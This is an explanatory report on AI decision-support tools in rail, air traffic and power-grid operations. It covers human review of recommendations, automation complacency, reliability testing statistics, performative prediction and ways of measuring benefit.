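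According to Pitane Blue (2023), Deutsche Bahn's tool for suburban trains avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 in Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main region. That is about 160 minutes a day across three networks. If each ran 900 trains a day, roughly the number on Munich's central line, the saving would average three or four seconds per train. The saving may still be worthwhile, since most trains need no help and a few may have saved a lot of time.

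The RCS-Dispo system at Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) also looks for missed connections. It forecasts the movements of some 4,000 trains in no more than a second, detects conflicts over tracks, turnarounds and connections, and suggests solutions, according to Global Railway Review. A separate module optimises traffic at bottlenecks such as the western entrance to Zurich. Academic research has focused less on passengers. SBB Lab (2021) observed that research on managing rail traffic concentrates on minimising overall train delay and has mostly developed apart from research on travel demand.

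In March 2026 the Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), set up by Germany's transport minister, recommended 22 measures to make the railways more reliable. They include AI assistance for train dispatching and binding agreements, signed by train companies, on how to resolve conflicts between their trains. Such agreements could settle some of the weights openly, before anyone knows whose train will be late.

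### Language models in operations centres

A language-model agent is a chatbot-like system that can also operate other software, for instance by looking up a train and changing its record. In an operations centre, its authority depends on which records it may change. The uses Deutsche Bahn has described mostly concern text. The company has been testing BahnGPT since November 2024. Richta found that it worked well for writing text and computer code but that railway tasks were harder, because there was too little training material. She suggested connecting language models to the company's digital rulebook so they could look up the relevant rule before answering. She insisted that invented answers are unacceptable wherever safety is at stake.

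In July 2026 Deutsche Bahn announced that AI would help its control centres process reports of disruption and pass the information to travellers more quickly. An assistant called Kiana will answer travellers' questions about their journeys. Under these plans, AI will help decide what travellers are told, while staff still decide which train goes first. Mistakes could still do harm. For example, passengers may walk away from a waiting connecting train if a message wrongly reports that it has left.

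The route-planning tools in airline operations centres are a different kind of software. At Alaska Airlines, for example, Flyways suggests routes and a dispatcher chooses among them. An Alaska manager told Rose that it still took a while to convince dispatchers that the tool would not "run rogue".

A language model could also propose an order for trains, and would no doubt explain it fluently. But DB InfraGO has to show that it treats train companies equally, and a plausible explanation does not prove that no fairer or faster plan was available. A more promising use might be to turn a dispatcher's instructions, such as "hold the last train to Lindau for the Zurich connection", into constraints for the solver. The dispatcher would have to check each constraint before the solver ran, because the solver would still return a workable plan if the model had picked the wrong train.

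## Human supervision in the control room

Operators often respond to worries about coordination systems by promising that a person approves every change. This approval protects travellers only if the reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation and stop it. Decades of experiments suggest that people find this difficult, and that it can become harder as the software improves.

### What a reviewer needs

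A system might recommend sending a flight west of a storm based on radar data that is 15 minutes old, when the storm has already moved onto the western route. A reviewer needs time to catch this mistake, but if 40 recommendations arrive in one stormy hour, a single reviewer has an average of 90 seconds for each.

She also needs information that did not come through the system. Its map shows the storm in its old position, so the recommendation looks sensible. A separate radar display, or a call to the facility beneath the storm, would reveal the problem. She then needs the skill to judge whether the storm will close the route or only pass close to it.

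Finally, she needs the power to refuse, which depends on how easy refusing is as well as on the rules. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a phone call and a written explanation, she will probably refuse less often. SMART's local managers have the formal power to decline a recommendation, but they also need the other three things.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar conditions. The people overseeing the system need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that will work in the time left. Without these, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding quick acceptance.

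### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, who end up with the hardest cases. Operators must also take over when the automation fails, which tends to happen in unusual conditions. But their skills fade without use, and someone who rarely runs a process has little chance to learn how it behaves.

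Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The same could happen at an airport. A planner who has assigned gates for fifteen years may know that a large aircraft at gate 22 blocks the taxiway behind it whenever a tug is late, but one who has only approved the software's choices may never have had to learn this.

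She also doubted that people could watch for rare faults. Studies of vigilance had shown that even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some of the best recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Traffic managers do different work, but they too could lose the habit of checking for themselves.

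### Experiments on monitoring

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on how well people monitor automation. Forty people took part, using a simplified flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates.

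When the software's reliability stayed constant, participants caught only about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants caught nearly all the faults the software missed when watching the gauges was their only task, so the earlier misses evidently happened because their attention was elsewhere, not because they couldn't see the faults.

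The software in this experiment failed every few minutes, while a reviewer in a control room might see no bad recommendations all morning. The participants were also not professional operators, who have more experience and more at stake. Still, most reviewers have other duties besides reviewing.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of the work, people generally performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A system that recommends a specific reroute is therefore riskier in this respect than one that only forecasts congestion.

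Speed may add to the problem. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people made decisions with an AI that gave them instant cues. Individuals averaged 87.1% accuracy when the cues were correct, but only 50.2% when the cues were misleading and the workload was high. The misleading cues were deliberate, so the result may overstate the harm from ordinary mistakes.

Simulated groups of eight, formed by combining individual answers, reached 99% accuracy with correct cues but only about 74% with misleading ones, partly because people tended to make the same errors. A chain of offices, like the one that reviews SMART's recommendations, could have the same weakness if every office relies on the same forecast.

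### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers sometimes reject good advice. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested 16 professional controllers who used automated advice to keep aircraft apart. Half of the advice secretly replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half was a colleague's different but workable solution, according to the student magazine Leonardo Times. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

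Controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft, the Dutch university that took part in the research. They may solve the same problem differently from one day to the next, or they may be wary of advice from any source, including a colleague. In either case, a refusal is weak evidence that the advice was bad.

The preference for familiar solutions is clearer in some studies than in others. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainees also accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few trainees, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

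*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an automated agent through 18 short runs, and in each run it advised turning one of two converging aircraft. The advice matched the controller's own habits or the group's habits, or came from a model that aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

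The experimenters also varied the explanation. Controllers saw a line showing the new heading, the line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the line, the diagram and a written reason. The closeness of the match affected how often controllers accepted the advice and how much they agreed with it. They responded better to the optimised advice when it kept the aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. They may therefore have objected to the safety margin, which a clearer explanation would not change.

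Each controller had supplied too few examples to train a reliable model, so the researchers used a simpler method for the personal advice. They built each personal model from consistent patterns in that controller's solutions.

A supplier could use these results to make its system more acceptable by training it to imitate each reviewer. This might save time and reduce pointless refusals. But a system that copies a reviewer's habits will probably copy her blind spots too, which would make her the wrong person to catch its mistakes. Neither experiment deliberately included dangerous advice, so they are better evidence of controllers' preferences than of their ability to catch dangerous advice.

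### Support for power-grid operators

When a power line is about to carry more electricity than it safely can, grid operators can often relieve it by switching connections at a substation, but there are far too many combinations to try by hand. An assistant described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) monitors the grid for such problems, recommends actions and projects their effects. It takes less than three seconds, and the operator must confirm an action before it is carried out. This speed leaves operators more time to check the advice, but it may also discourage them from thinking of their own solutions.

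One way to keep operators thinking is to show them several options instead of a single answer. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, shows several strategies for preventing overloads in the next 24 hours, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that this approach uses operators' expertise better than advice they can only accept or reject, and that it reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software. The paper is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027.

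Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, though four needed some help. The average score was 90 out of 100, but trust was lower, at 69.

Three operators then did larger tasks. They rated the tool's usability at about 92 and their workload at zero. These scores probably make the tool look better than it is, because the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent performance in the first round. Operators also seem unlikely to have zero workload when several lines are close to overloading.

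The test included no poor strategies for operators to detect, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they can supervise it. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of the exact switches to change, because they already knew which ones were involved. Skipping it is sensible when the strategy is good, but if the software proposed the wrong switch, the drawing might be the last chance to notice before the work began.

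AI4REALNET has since defined 62 measures and 12 scenarios for broader tests, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on the project. The scenarios include simulated failures and cyberattacks, and the measures cover operators' workload and trust as well as the software's performance. Published results from operators are still scarce, and the GridOptions study remains the clearest example.

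Automation can also move work from one person to another. A tool that makes dispatching easier might leave drivers with more last-minute changes, which a test of a single reviewer would not show. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) examines partly automated train driving through simulations with several roles, and considers its effects on drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers.

### Oversight beyond the control room

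A reviewer sees one recommendation at a time, so she may not notice a fault that appears only across hundreds of them. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. They apply this division to tools that predict aircraft paths, warn of conflicts and suggest resolutions.

| Layer | Who does it in air traffic control | What they look at | What they can do |
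|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Alerts and predictions, compared with radar and other evidence | Change or reject advice, or switch off a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Error patterns, rejected advice and replays of incidents | Retrain or redesign the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Logs, incident reports and audit findings | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend the system |

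In the example of the old radar data, the real-time reviewer might catch one bad reroute. Safety engineers could find that the data arrives late whenever traffic is heavy, and repair the connection. A compliance officer could ask why the operator let the system make recommendations from data older than its own rules allowed.

These people depend on one another for information. If the reviewer rejects the reroute but records no reason, the engineers may think the rejection was a matter of personal preference. They also need the system's intermediate steps to trace the error. Gaube and colleagues suggest logging the wind estimate and the aircraft's assumed performance when a system predicts a flight path, so that experts can see which was wrong if the prediction is bad.

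The air traffic example also reveals some weak points. Controllers may be too busy to oversee the software properly. It may be unclear whether a controller or a supervisor should act, so each may assume the other will. Safety incidents are the main measure of success, followed by late arrivals. These priorities would need adjusting for a coordination system, because most of its mistakes cause delays but not safety incidents.

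The framework is for planning oversight, and Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether it prevents errors. They applied it to four fields by filling in a template for each. In the hiring example, this revealed a risk that two people with overlapping duties would each leave the job to the other. An operator could use the template to find similar gaps in a control room before they cause an accident.

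They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human supervision. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they notice and correct bad output while the system is still running. In synergy, people and software together do better than either would alone. An operator that promises human review may have only one of these goals in mind, and a test of one provides little evidence about the others.

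### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of recommendations a reviewer rejects, doesn't show how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong recommendations from good ones. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations a day and two are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 198 good ones makes 10.9 overrides a day on average, a rate of about 5.5%. A second reviewer who pays no attention and rejects the same number at random has the same rate. A third who catches both wrong recommendations and rejects no good ones has a rate of 1%.

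| Reviewer | Wrong ones caught per day | Good ones rejected per day | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half | 1.00 | 9.9 | 5.5% |
| Rejects at random | 0.11 | 10.8 | 5.5% |
| Catches all | 2.00 | 8.9 | 5.5% |

All three reviewers have the same override rate, but the inattentive one catches a wrong recommendation only about once every nine days. Even the reviewer who catches both wrong recommendations is mistaken in about four in five overrides.

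Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If a faulty data feed raised the number of wrong recommendations to ten a day, the first reviewer's rate would rise to 7.25%, but it could rise by the same amount because she had become more nervous. If the rate falls, the software may have improved, or she may have stopped checking its recommendations.

The operator would do better to measure separately how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch and how many good ones they reject. This is difficult in normal operation, because the effects of a bad reroute that reviewers approve may be mistaken for those of ordinary bad weather, and nobody can observe how a rejected reroute would have turned out. Experienced colleagues could judge a sample afterwards, but with only 1% of recommendations wrong, a random sample of 50 would probably contain no wrong ones.

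### What might help

Seeded errors can be used to measure more directly how often a reviewer catches mistakes. The operator inserts recommendations it knows are wrong, and a separate check blocks any that the reviewer accepts. At four a day, the operator would have 100 results after 25 days. If the reviewer caught 50 of the errors, her true detection rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

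Seeding might also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the example above, 1% of recommendations are wrong, and four seeded errors a day would raise this to about 3%, which may be too small a change to help much. The seeded errors must also resemble real ones, and engineers can seed only the mistakes they have thought of.

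Showing operators how uncertain a system is can direct their attention to the recommendations that need it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for grid software that warns operators in advance when its confidence in its next action is low. AI4REALNET (2026) includes an alarm function in its grid assistant, and the open-source version will have modules for estimating uncertainty, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.

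Suppose the system marks 20 of the 200 recommendations as uncertain, and these include, on average, 1.5 of the two wrong ones. A reviewer with ten hours could spend three minutes on every recommendation, or 12 minutes on each uncertain one and two on each of the others. If the second approach let her catch 80% of the errors among the uncertain ones and 20% of the rest, she would catch 1.3 errors a day instead of one.

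This works only if the system tends to be unsure when it is wrong. With the old radar data, it might be confident. Explanations have a similar limit. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explaining incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task did not reduce the harm the advice did. A reviewer can follow a clear explanation and still not know that the data behind it is out of date.

Practising without the system can help staff keep their skills. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) briefly returned an automated monitoring task to people, who were afterwards better at detecting the automation's failures. This suggests that practice can improve supervision as well as prepare staff to work manually during an outage. But the experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it does not show how often a traffic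 manager would need to practise over a career. Practising on live traffic could cause delays that the software would have prevented, which is a good reason to use a simulator.

Limiting workload probably has the strongest case, since participants in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the faults the automation missed when they had no other task. An operator could cap the number of recommendations per reviewer, suppress those that save only a minute or two, and add staff before a forecast storm. But demand for review is highest when staff are busiest. Deutsche Bahn's dispatchers already leave recommendations unused when many conflicts occur at once. Extra warnings can make this worse, because a stream of alerts can overwhelm the people it should help (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*).

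### When review does harm

The evidence for human review, on which all these remedies rely, is less favourable than one might expect. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) discusses Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

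Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test, since the pair in that experiment still did far better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI to begin with. A local manager who knows a runway is about to close may well be better than the software on that point, even if she is worse at predicting traffic across the country.

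Suppose that in the earlier example each wrong recommendation adds 60 minutes of delay and each good one saves ten. The reviewer who catches half the errors prevents 60 minutes of delay a day, but her 9.9 mistaken rejections lose 99 minutes of savings. Total delay would be 39 minutes a day lower if she approved everything. If she rejected only 2% of the good recommendations, review would save about 20 minutes a day. Review would also reduce delay at her original rejection rate if each wrong recommendation added more than 99 minutes, as one that forced several flights to divert easily could.

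Some decisions must be made too quickly for human review. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing a power grid within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures. They would let software act alone there, within limits that people have set beforehand, and require human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service. This scheme uses human judgment where there is time for it, but it is based on argument rather than experiment.

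The same reasoning applies to slower decisions. If the reviewer looked only at the 20 uncertain recommendations and caught 80% of the errors among them, she would prevent 72 minutes of delay and forgo about nine minutes of savings, a net gain of 63 minutes a day, although 0.8 wrong recommendations would still get through. The FAA has promised that its staff review every SMART recommendation. On these invented but plausible figures, that would leave passengers worse off, unless the reviewers were much better at recognising good advice.

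## Testing reliability and measuring benefit

If reviewers catch only some bad recommendations, an operator needs to know how many bad ones the system makes and whether the good ones help enough to justify using it. The operator can gather this evidence in five stages: replaying past days, running simulations, running the software alongside staff without acting on its recommendations, using it on a limited scale, and using it more widely. Each stage can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss, but mistakes in the last two affect real passengers.

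### From past days to live traffic

In a replay, engineers feed the software the records of a past day and compare its forecasts with what happened. A replay takes few resources, and engineers can choose the fifty worst storms of the last ten years. They must give the software only the data that was available at each moment. If the data for 14:00 includes a landing time that somebody corrected at 15:00, the forecast will look better than it could have been in use. A replay also can't show the results of a different decision. If the software would have sent a flight west of a storm, the records don't show how crowded the western route would have become, because the flight never went there.

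Simulation fills this gap with a model of the airspace, in which the rerouted flight takes up room and delays others. Engineers can also cut off the weather data or close a runway to see how the software responds. But the results depend on the model's assumptions, which may include airlines accepting every reroute within a minute, even though a real dispatcher might call to object.

The software can then run alongside staff on live data, with nobody acting on its recommendations. This trial tests how the software handles late and missing messages, and it is the cleanest test of the forecasts because nobody changes the traffic in response to them. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether the recommendations reduce delay or whether reviewers would catch the bad ones.

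Limited use at a few airports does test this, and keeps the harm small if something goes wrong. But a short trial covers only the conditions that occur during it. SMART's Washington trial ran from late September to early November, after the main thunderstorm season, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence of how SMART would perform in July.

Only wider use shows what happens when many people rely on the software at once. An operator can learn more from this stage by adding sites in random order, a few at a time, and comparing them with the sites still waiting. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres at the same time, which left it no centres for comparison. At every stage, the operator should also decide beforehand which result would make it stop, so that it can't choose its standard after seeing the figures.

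### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each recommendation has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. It works when n is above 30. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in the *Japanese Journal of Biometrics*, interpret it to mean that if an event has not happened to any of n patients, it could quite possibly happen to three of the next n.

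The FAA has not said whether any of SMART's first 180 reroutes went wrong. If none did, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.65%, or one in 60, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 go wrong would take about 30,000 reroutes without a failure. At the trial's rate of 180 in 50 days, that would take nearly 23 years, though national use should produce reroutes faster. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

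These figures also depend on what the operator counts as a failure. Rerouting one flight might save it ten minutes but delay two others by fifteen minutes each. If the operator doesn't check the other flights, it records the reroute as a success.

### When many flights share a storm

The 3/n rule assumes independent cases, but weather makes reroutes dependent. Thirty flights on one afternoon may all rely on the same storm forecast, and if it is wrong, many of their new routes will be bad. Suppose the 180 reroutes were made on 12 stormy days, and all the reroutes on a given day succeeded or failed together. The operator would have only 12 independent cases, and the upper bound would be 22%.

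In practice the dependence is probably weaker than this. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model with two numbers. One is x, the overall chance of failure, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. When λ equals x, the cases are independent. When λ is larger, failures come in clusters. The chance of n successes in a row is

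(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose 5% of reroutes go wrong. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 180 reroutes is about one in 10,000. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 37%. The upper bound on the failure rate after 180 reroutes without a failure would then be nearly 14% instead of 1.65%.

Salako and Zhao applied their method to the safety system of a nuclear power plant and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that in some situations a system that has run without failure deserves less confidence than one that has failed a few times. For example, if λ equals 1, the system either always works or always fails, so the thousandth success adds no evidence beyond the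 first. A few failures scattered among the successes would at least rule out that case.

An operator should report how many separate storms its trial covered, as well as how many flights, because ten reroutes in each of 18 storms are better evidence than 180 reroutes in one storm.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the software, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

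t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours already to have even odds of a billion more. Strong earlier evidence can improve these odds, but the observer needs a source for it.

Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

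A supplier's past success is only limited evidence that its next system will work. If a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier with four successful airline systems would have a five-in-six chance of succeeding again, but only if the new project closely resembled the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the same software can be much more reliable in one setting than in another, which is a reason for caution when extending a trial from Washington to the whole country.

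They were mainly concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A coordination system whose usual mistake wastes a quarter of an hour does not need to meet that standard. A trial of reasonable length could show that fewer than one recommendation in 100 makes things worse, but not much about the rare plan that sends far too many aircraft into one controller's airspace.

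Computers have since become fast enough to simulate 30,000 cases easily. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, accepts that this helps but points out that engineers then have to trust both the simulator and the test oracle, the rule that decides whether each answer was right. That rule is hard to write for a reroute because several routes may be acceptable and the best one depends on what everybody else does.

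### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Acting on a system's warnings can also distort the records used to judge it. Suppose a system gives 100 warnings of congestion, all of which would have come true if nobody had acted. Staff reroute flights in 90 cases, and the congestion never forms. The records show 100 warnings but ten cases of congestion, so the system appears to be wrong 90% of the time. If engineers retrain it on these records, it will learn that such conditions rarely lead to congestion.

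A prediction can also cause the delay it predicts. If a system predicts that an aircraft will be late, the handler may send its crew to another aircraft first, which then makes the original aircraft late.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative, and mention traffic forecasts as an example. Let m be a model and D(m) the records that result when people act on its forecasts. Ordinary training assumes fixed records D and looks for the model with the smallest error on them. With feedback, the error in actual use is

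error of m on D(m)

so changing the model also changes the records against which it is judged. Retraining follows the rule

next model = the model with the smallest error on D(current model)

A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the records it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, if a small change to the model has only a small effect on the records, retraining reaches a stable model that is close to the optimal one. Without such conditions, a stable model may not be close to optimal, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where it can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal model.

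Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a simpler formula that works well for a congested piece of airspace:

outcome = s + b × forecast

Here s is the outcome without any forecast, and b measures how people react to one. Suppose 20 excess flights are heading for the airspace, and staff reroute 0.8 flights for each excess flight in the forecast. Then s is 20 and b is −0.8. If engineers retrain the model after every similar storm, and each new forecast matches the last outcome, the forecasts swing back and forth.

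| Storm | Forecast of excess flights | Excess flights after staff react |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 16.8 |
| Third | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| Fourth | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| Eventually | 11.1 | 11.1 |

The model ends up perfectly accurate, but passengers are worse off than in the first storm, when its forecast was wrong by 16 flights. A forecast of 25 would have removed the congestion. Accuracy measured after people have reacted is therefore a poor target for training. The model should predict the 20 flights that would arrive if nobody acted, and staff should decide separately how many to move.

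Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both numbers in this formula, s and b. The forecast changes by −16 and then by +12.8, and the ratio between these changes is −0.8. Adding 0.8 times the forecast of 20 to the first outcome of 4 gives the original b of 20. But this works only if s and b stay the same, and they may change from one storm to the next.

A more practical remedy is to save the flight plans from before each warning and record whether anyone acted on it. Engineers can then estimate how many flights would have arrived if nobody had acted. Forecasts made while the software ran without affecting operations are also useful, because nobody had reacted to them. The operator could also choose a few minor warnings at random and not act on them, to see whether they come true, though this would be hard to justify for a severe storm.

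Feedback is also easy to mistake for drift, because both make forecasts stop matching outcomes. Retraining may be the right response to a new timetable, but it would make things worse if the forecasts were wrong because staff had prevented congestion.

### When everyone reacts to the same forecast

The problem grows when several organisations use one forecast. Suppose a storm blocks a route, and the airspace to the west has room for 12 more flights an hour. Four airlines each see the space and move five flights into it. Any one of them could have done this safely, but together they exceed the limit by eight. Hardt mentions the same effect among drivers, who jam the route their navigation software recommends.

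The formula shows how this can make forecasts unstable. Suppose the air traffic authority removes 0.6 flights for each excess flight in the forecast, and the airlines, acting separately, remove another 0.6. If only one of them acts, b is −0.6 and the forecast becomes stable after repeated retraining. If both act, b is −1.2, and a forecast of 20 excess flights leads to 24 reroutes, leaving four places unused while the neighbouring airspace fills up. If engineers retrain on that result, the next forecast will be four spare places. If the authority and airlines respond by sending more flights, they will produce an excess of nearly 25, and the swings will keep growing.

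Hardt proves that engineers can stop this by shrinking each forecast. Dividing by 1.5 would be enough here. The forecast would settle at about 7 excess flights and the outcome at about 11, so the forecast would be stable but always too low.

A trial with a single airline would not reveal any of this. Conditions can also change when many parties take part. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, describes models in which several parties retrain at once and models in which people lose trust after wrong predictions. Both kinds can reach a stable state only under certain conditions. If dispatchers stop believing the warnings after a bad week, b moves towards zero, and a forecast adjusted for their old reactions will be wrong again.

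A shared supplier could make these reactions more alike. Air Space Intelligence already supplies both the FAA and Alaska Airlines. If the FAA and several airlines rely on the same storm forecast, an error in it will affect them all, whereas different forecasts might send some flights east and some west. But a shared system could also prevent the crowding by dividing the 12 places among the airlines before any of them moves. That depends on how the supplier has designed it and on whether competing airlines are willing to let one system allocate the space. An operator could test for crowding by simulating what happens when every user accepts the same recommendation at once.

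### Measuring the benefit

An accurate and dependable system may still not save much time. Comparing delays before and after its introduction is the easiest way to measure its benefit, but can be badly misleading because operators tend to introduce new tools after a bad period, and bad periods are often followed by better ones anyway. A mild autumn or a cut in flights would also reduce delays, and the improvement could be wrongly credited to the system.

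A fairer method is for the operator to decide at random each morning, perhaps by tossing a coin, whether staff will see the recommendations that day. Over enough days, storms and staff shortages should fall about equally on both groups of days. Whole days work better than hours because a reroute at 14:00 can still affect flights at 17:00. A quiet night usually clears most of these effects, but some aircraft and crews will still be in the wrong place the next morning.

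The comparison should include every flight, not only those for which staff accepted a recommendation, because staff may accept the easiest reroutes and delay may move to flights for which the system made no recommendation. The comparison should also cover neighbouring airports. Otherwise, the operator could count delay it has moved to them as delay saved.

The main difficulty is that delays vary so much from day to day. Suppose the average delay per flight typically differs by eight minutes from one day to another, and the system saves two minutes per flight. The operator would need about 500 days to have an 80% chance of detecting this saving. If adjusting for weather and traffic halved the unexplained variation, about 125 days would be enough. On these invented but plausible figures, even the 90-day validation that the FAA originally planned for SMART would be rather short.

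When staff need the system every day, the operator can compare matched days instead. Analysts pair each day with the system with an earlier day that had similar storms, traffic and staffing, then compare the delays. They should choose the pairs before they see the results. Matching can account only for differences that someone has recorded. If the airport also opened a new taxiway, analysts might credit the system with a reduction in delays that the taxiway caused.

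### Claims about road signals

Traffic lights are a good example of how claims of benefit compare with the evidence. Some adaptive signals change their timing continuously as traffic changes. Google's Green Light works more slowly, recommending new timings that city engineers can accept. It uses driving trends from Google Maps, so the city needs no new sensors. The changes can be small. In Boston, engineers kept one light green seven seconds longer and another three seconds longer, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025).

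| Source | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to 30% fewer stops | Google's own early figures, before and after the change |
| City of Boston | 21% and 24% less delay at two junctions | The city's own figures, including one of its best junctions |
| Boston official | 13.5% average reduction across 114 junctions | The city's own figures |
| University of Michigan | Better peak traffic flow with 34 retimed signals | A study of a different system |

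Google Research's *Green Light* presents the 30% figure as a potential result, based on early numbers. A footnote in Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* attributes the figure to the company's analysis of traffic before and after tests in 2022 and 2023. Popular Science said in 2023 that Google had not published official numbers.

The City of Boston reports 33% and 34% fewer unnecessary stops at its two named junctions, slightly more than Google's maximum. The average across all 114 junctions is much lower, at 13.5%. Axios describes this as a reduction in traffic, but it more likely refers to stops or delay, since a longer green light doesn't reduce the number of cars. The average is more useful to another city, which can't expect all its junctions to improve as much as Boston's best ones did.

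There seems to be no independent evaluation of Green Light. The Michigan study, which the Better Cities Project cites in support of Green Light, used data from General Motors vehicles to retime signals in the town of Birmingham. It supports the plausible idea that data from cars can improve signal timing, but it doesn't show how well Google's recommendations do this.

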